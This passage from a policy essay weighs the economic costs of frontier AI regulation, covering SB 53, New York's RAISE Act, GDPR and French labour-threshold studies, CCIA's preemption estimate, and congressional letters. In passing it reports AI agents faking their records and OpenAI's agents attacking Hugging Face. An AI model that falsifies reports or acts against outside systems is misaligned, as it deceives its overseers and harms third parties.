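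Exposed secrets are a smaller problem under the present laws because the most sensitive filings are confidential. The July version of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish their assessments of risk from models used internally. The final law instead requires them to send summaries to the state in confidence, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. Developers can also redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

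A leaked secret hurts the company that owned it more than it hurts innovation in general. If a developer had to publish how it caught agents faking their records, its rivals could copy the method and their models would be safer. A leaked training method could do more harm to innovation, because companies would have less reason to pay for research that everyone else got free.

### What happened in other industries

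Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more than any AI law. It took effect in May 2018 and covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, first released in 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to American deals, the number of European deals fell by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%.

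This is a reasonable comparison, but it covers only about four months after the law took effect. Some investors may have postponed deals until they understood the rules. Others may have moved money from Europe to America, in which case the gap between the two regions would overstate Europe's loss.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found an even larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by half. They estimated that, in the long run, this would reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third.

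Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the fall in new apps is the more worrying result. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, and a few of those never released might have done so. The study mostly compares the same store before and after the law, which makes it hard to rule out other causes, such as changes in Google's own policies. It also doesn't estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

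The best evidence about thresholds comes from France, where many labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen linked firms' size to their patents. Firms just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate than slightly smaller ones. They also responded less when demand for their products grew, presumably because a successful invention would have pushed them over the threshold. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimated that the rules reduced French innovation by between 5% and 6%. The loss was mainly in minor improvements, and the rules discouraged radical inventions much less.

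These studies are good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, especially among small firms. But GDPR restricted how companies could use personal data, which many apps depended on for income. A reporting law doesn't stop a developer from training or selling anything. It also covers perhaps a dozen companies, all with large budgets, whereas GDPR applied even to one-person app makers.

Rules for frontier developers could do more damage in one respect, because thousands of companies build products on a handful of models and a delay at one developer could hold up many of its customers. This is a stronger argument against slow approval than against reporting. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue employed ten people to handle reporting and passed on the cost, its customers would pay only two cents more per $100.

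Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after study of a frontier AI law. SB 53 is less than a year old and covers too few companies for ordinary statistics to show much. Its effects would also be hard to separate from those of that year's investment boom.

Some forecasts concern broader AI laws. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would eliminate 40,000 jobs and reduce the state's output by $7 billion. That law was about discrimination in automated decisions, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, again used chatbots to estimate that another broad bill would cost a company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. California's State Water Board had warned that the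 bill might cover Excel workbooks. These estimates may be a fair warning about vague definitions, but they are weak evidence about a law on catastrophic risk.

### Smaller firms and the thresholds

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the law does little to protect the company from start-ups. Before it passed, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the extra duties from $100 million to $500 million and excluded all models below the computing threshold. The definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much computing the company itself uses, so a start-up that adapts someone else's large model for hospitals, for example, would not normally count.

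The French result suggests that some companies might limit their revenue to stay below $500 million, but a fast-growing AI developer seems unlikely to do so. If its revenue doubles every year, it will go from $450 million to $550 million in about three and a half months, and giving up that growth to save even $4 million a year would make little sense.

The computing threshold is easier to manipulate. A developer could avoid SB 53 by training a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, probably losing very little performance. That would harm oversight more than innovation. Lowering the threshold would catch such models but also cover more small companies, so it would be better to keep the duties light for companies with modest budgets.

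New York lawmakers are considering a second threshold based on spending. Their RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The act would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out.

Spending is a good test of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but the proposed fines would be a bigger worry for smaller developers. A repeat violation could cost $3 million a day, or $90 million over 30 days. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, that is 18% of revenue, compared with 0.6% under the present maximum. A company facing that risk might hire more lawyers than the filings require. The state could reduce this problem by giving companies a short period to correct an honest mistake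 before the daily fines begin.

Schruers argued in the December discussion that inconsistent state rules would be hardest on smaller businesses and might lead some services to leave certain states. This concern applies more to rules for consumer chatbots than to rules for frontier reporting. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says New York's changes could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

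### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 from overriding state AI laws, with $39 billion coming from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue. It suggests that the money could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen.

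The estimate of contract savings starts with a finding from CCIA's own research that AI tools make workers 15% more productive. It assumes that a single national rulebook would raise AI use among professional services firms by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, so the estimated savings are 3% of the $1.3 trillion that the government might spend on such firms over ten years.

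CCIA offers no evidence for the 20% figure, and the multiplication works only if the figure means 20 percentage points. If 40% of workers use AI now, a 20% rise would take that to 48%, an increase of eight points. The productivity gain would then be 1.2% and the savings about $16 billion, even if the firms passed the whole gain on to the government.

The more serious problem with the tax figure is that CCIA credits preemption with all the economic gains projected from AI. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 if state laws remained. CCIA started with a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. That comes to $659 billion in 2035, of which the government would collect 17.3%, or $114 billion. Adding the smaller amounts from earlier years gives $561 billion.

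In its written argument, CCIA makes a more modest claim, that state laws would only slow adoption and push most of the benefits beyond 2035. Its yearly figures imply smaller losses under less extreme assumptions. If state laws delayed the entire economic benefit of AI by one year, the government would lose $114 billion in tax over the period, a fifth of CCIA's estimate. If they reduced the benefit by 5% in every year, it would lose $28 billion. Even these are large effects to expect from state laws, and CCIA gives no evidence for either.

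The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. In May 2025, an earlier version, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), put the savings at up to $269 billion. Six months later the total had more than doubled, although CCIA had cut its figure for AI's effect on productivity from 25% to 15%. The increase came from using a different economic forecast for the tax revenue.

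Neither version subtracts anything for the harm that state laws might prevent. Both also cover every kind of state AI law, so Congress can't use them to work out what it would gain by overriding only the few that deal with frontier developers. The estimate is best read as a calculation of how valuable AI might be to the Treasury, rather than of the figure described in its title.

### Jordan's letters about political influence

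Oversight can also affect what AI models say. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He said he wanted to find out whether officials had pushed the companies into censorship, and to inform new laws.

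These demands were letters, so the companies were free to refuse them, although some reports described them as subpoenas. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* did so, and added that they covered five years of documents. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, an index of its correspondence, lists the 16 demands as requests "for information", whereas it lists eight demands made to technology companies two weeks earlier as subpoenas. The index runs to July 2026 and shows no later subpoena to the companies on this subject.

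Jordan did subpoena OpenAI in a different inquiry. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) lists ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that had to hand over their communications with foreign governments. Together, the companies had produced thousands of documents by March 2026.

Jordan was asking a legitimate question in 2025, because Congress should know if officials secretly pressed companies to change their models' outputs. But his letters could also put pressure on the companies. Engadget reported that he sought messages about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". A company that expected more such letters might stop working on those problems, whether or not any official had behaved improperly. After January 2027, a Democratic chair could push companies in the opposite direction.

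There seems to be no public evidence that the letters changed any model's answers. Such evidence would be hard to find because developers constantly adjust their models for many reasons. The risk is still worth taking seriously because affected users might never notice.

A committee could reduce this risk by asking the government for the officials' messages first, and by not asking companies to defend their rules on lawful political speech. A reporting law carries less of this risk than a letter. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a developer can comply with it regardless of its model's output on politics.

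### What oversight could be worth

The main benefit supporters claim for oversight is that it will find faults before they do serious damage. If ten developers each spent $4 million a year on compliance and a state spent $2 million supervising them, the total would be $42 million. Even with no other benefit, oversight would cover that cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, by about four percentage points. If each developer instead spent $1.1 million, the chatbots' high estimate for New York, a cut of 1.3 points would be enough.

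Nobody knows whether reporting laws reduce the risk by that much. SB 53 didn't stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. There is better evidence for letting outsiders look for faults, since a METR researcher found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal security in three weeks. That exercise was voluntary, but it suggests that spending money on skilled examiners would do more good than spending it on longer filings.

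Smaller savings matter too. OpenAI's search of its old logs would cost as much in 84 days as the hypothetical system would in a year. A law requiring quarterly counts of its agents' violations would have made the company do some of that work earlier, with fewer months of records to search and fewer victims to notify.

Supporters also hope that oversight will make people trust AI more and therefore use it more. PYMNTS found that 89% of businesses used AI agents but that 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Some of those businesses might give agents more to do if an independent auditor had checked them, though the survey doesn't show this. An audit could also persuade them to give agents less to do, which would be a benefit if the agents were unsafe, even though it would look like slower innovation in the adoption figures.
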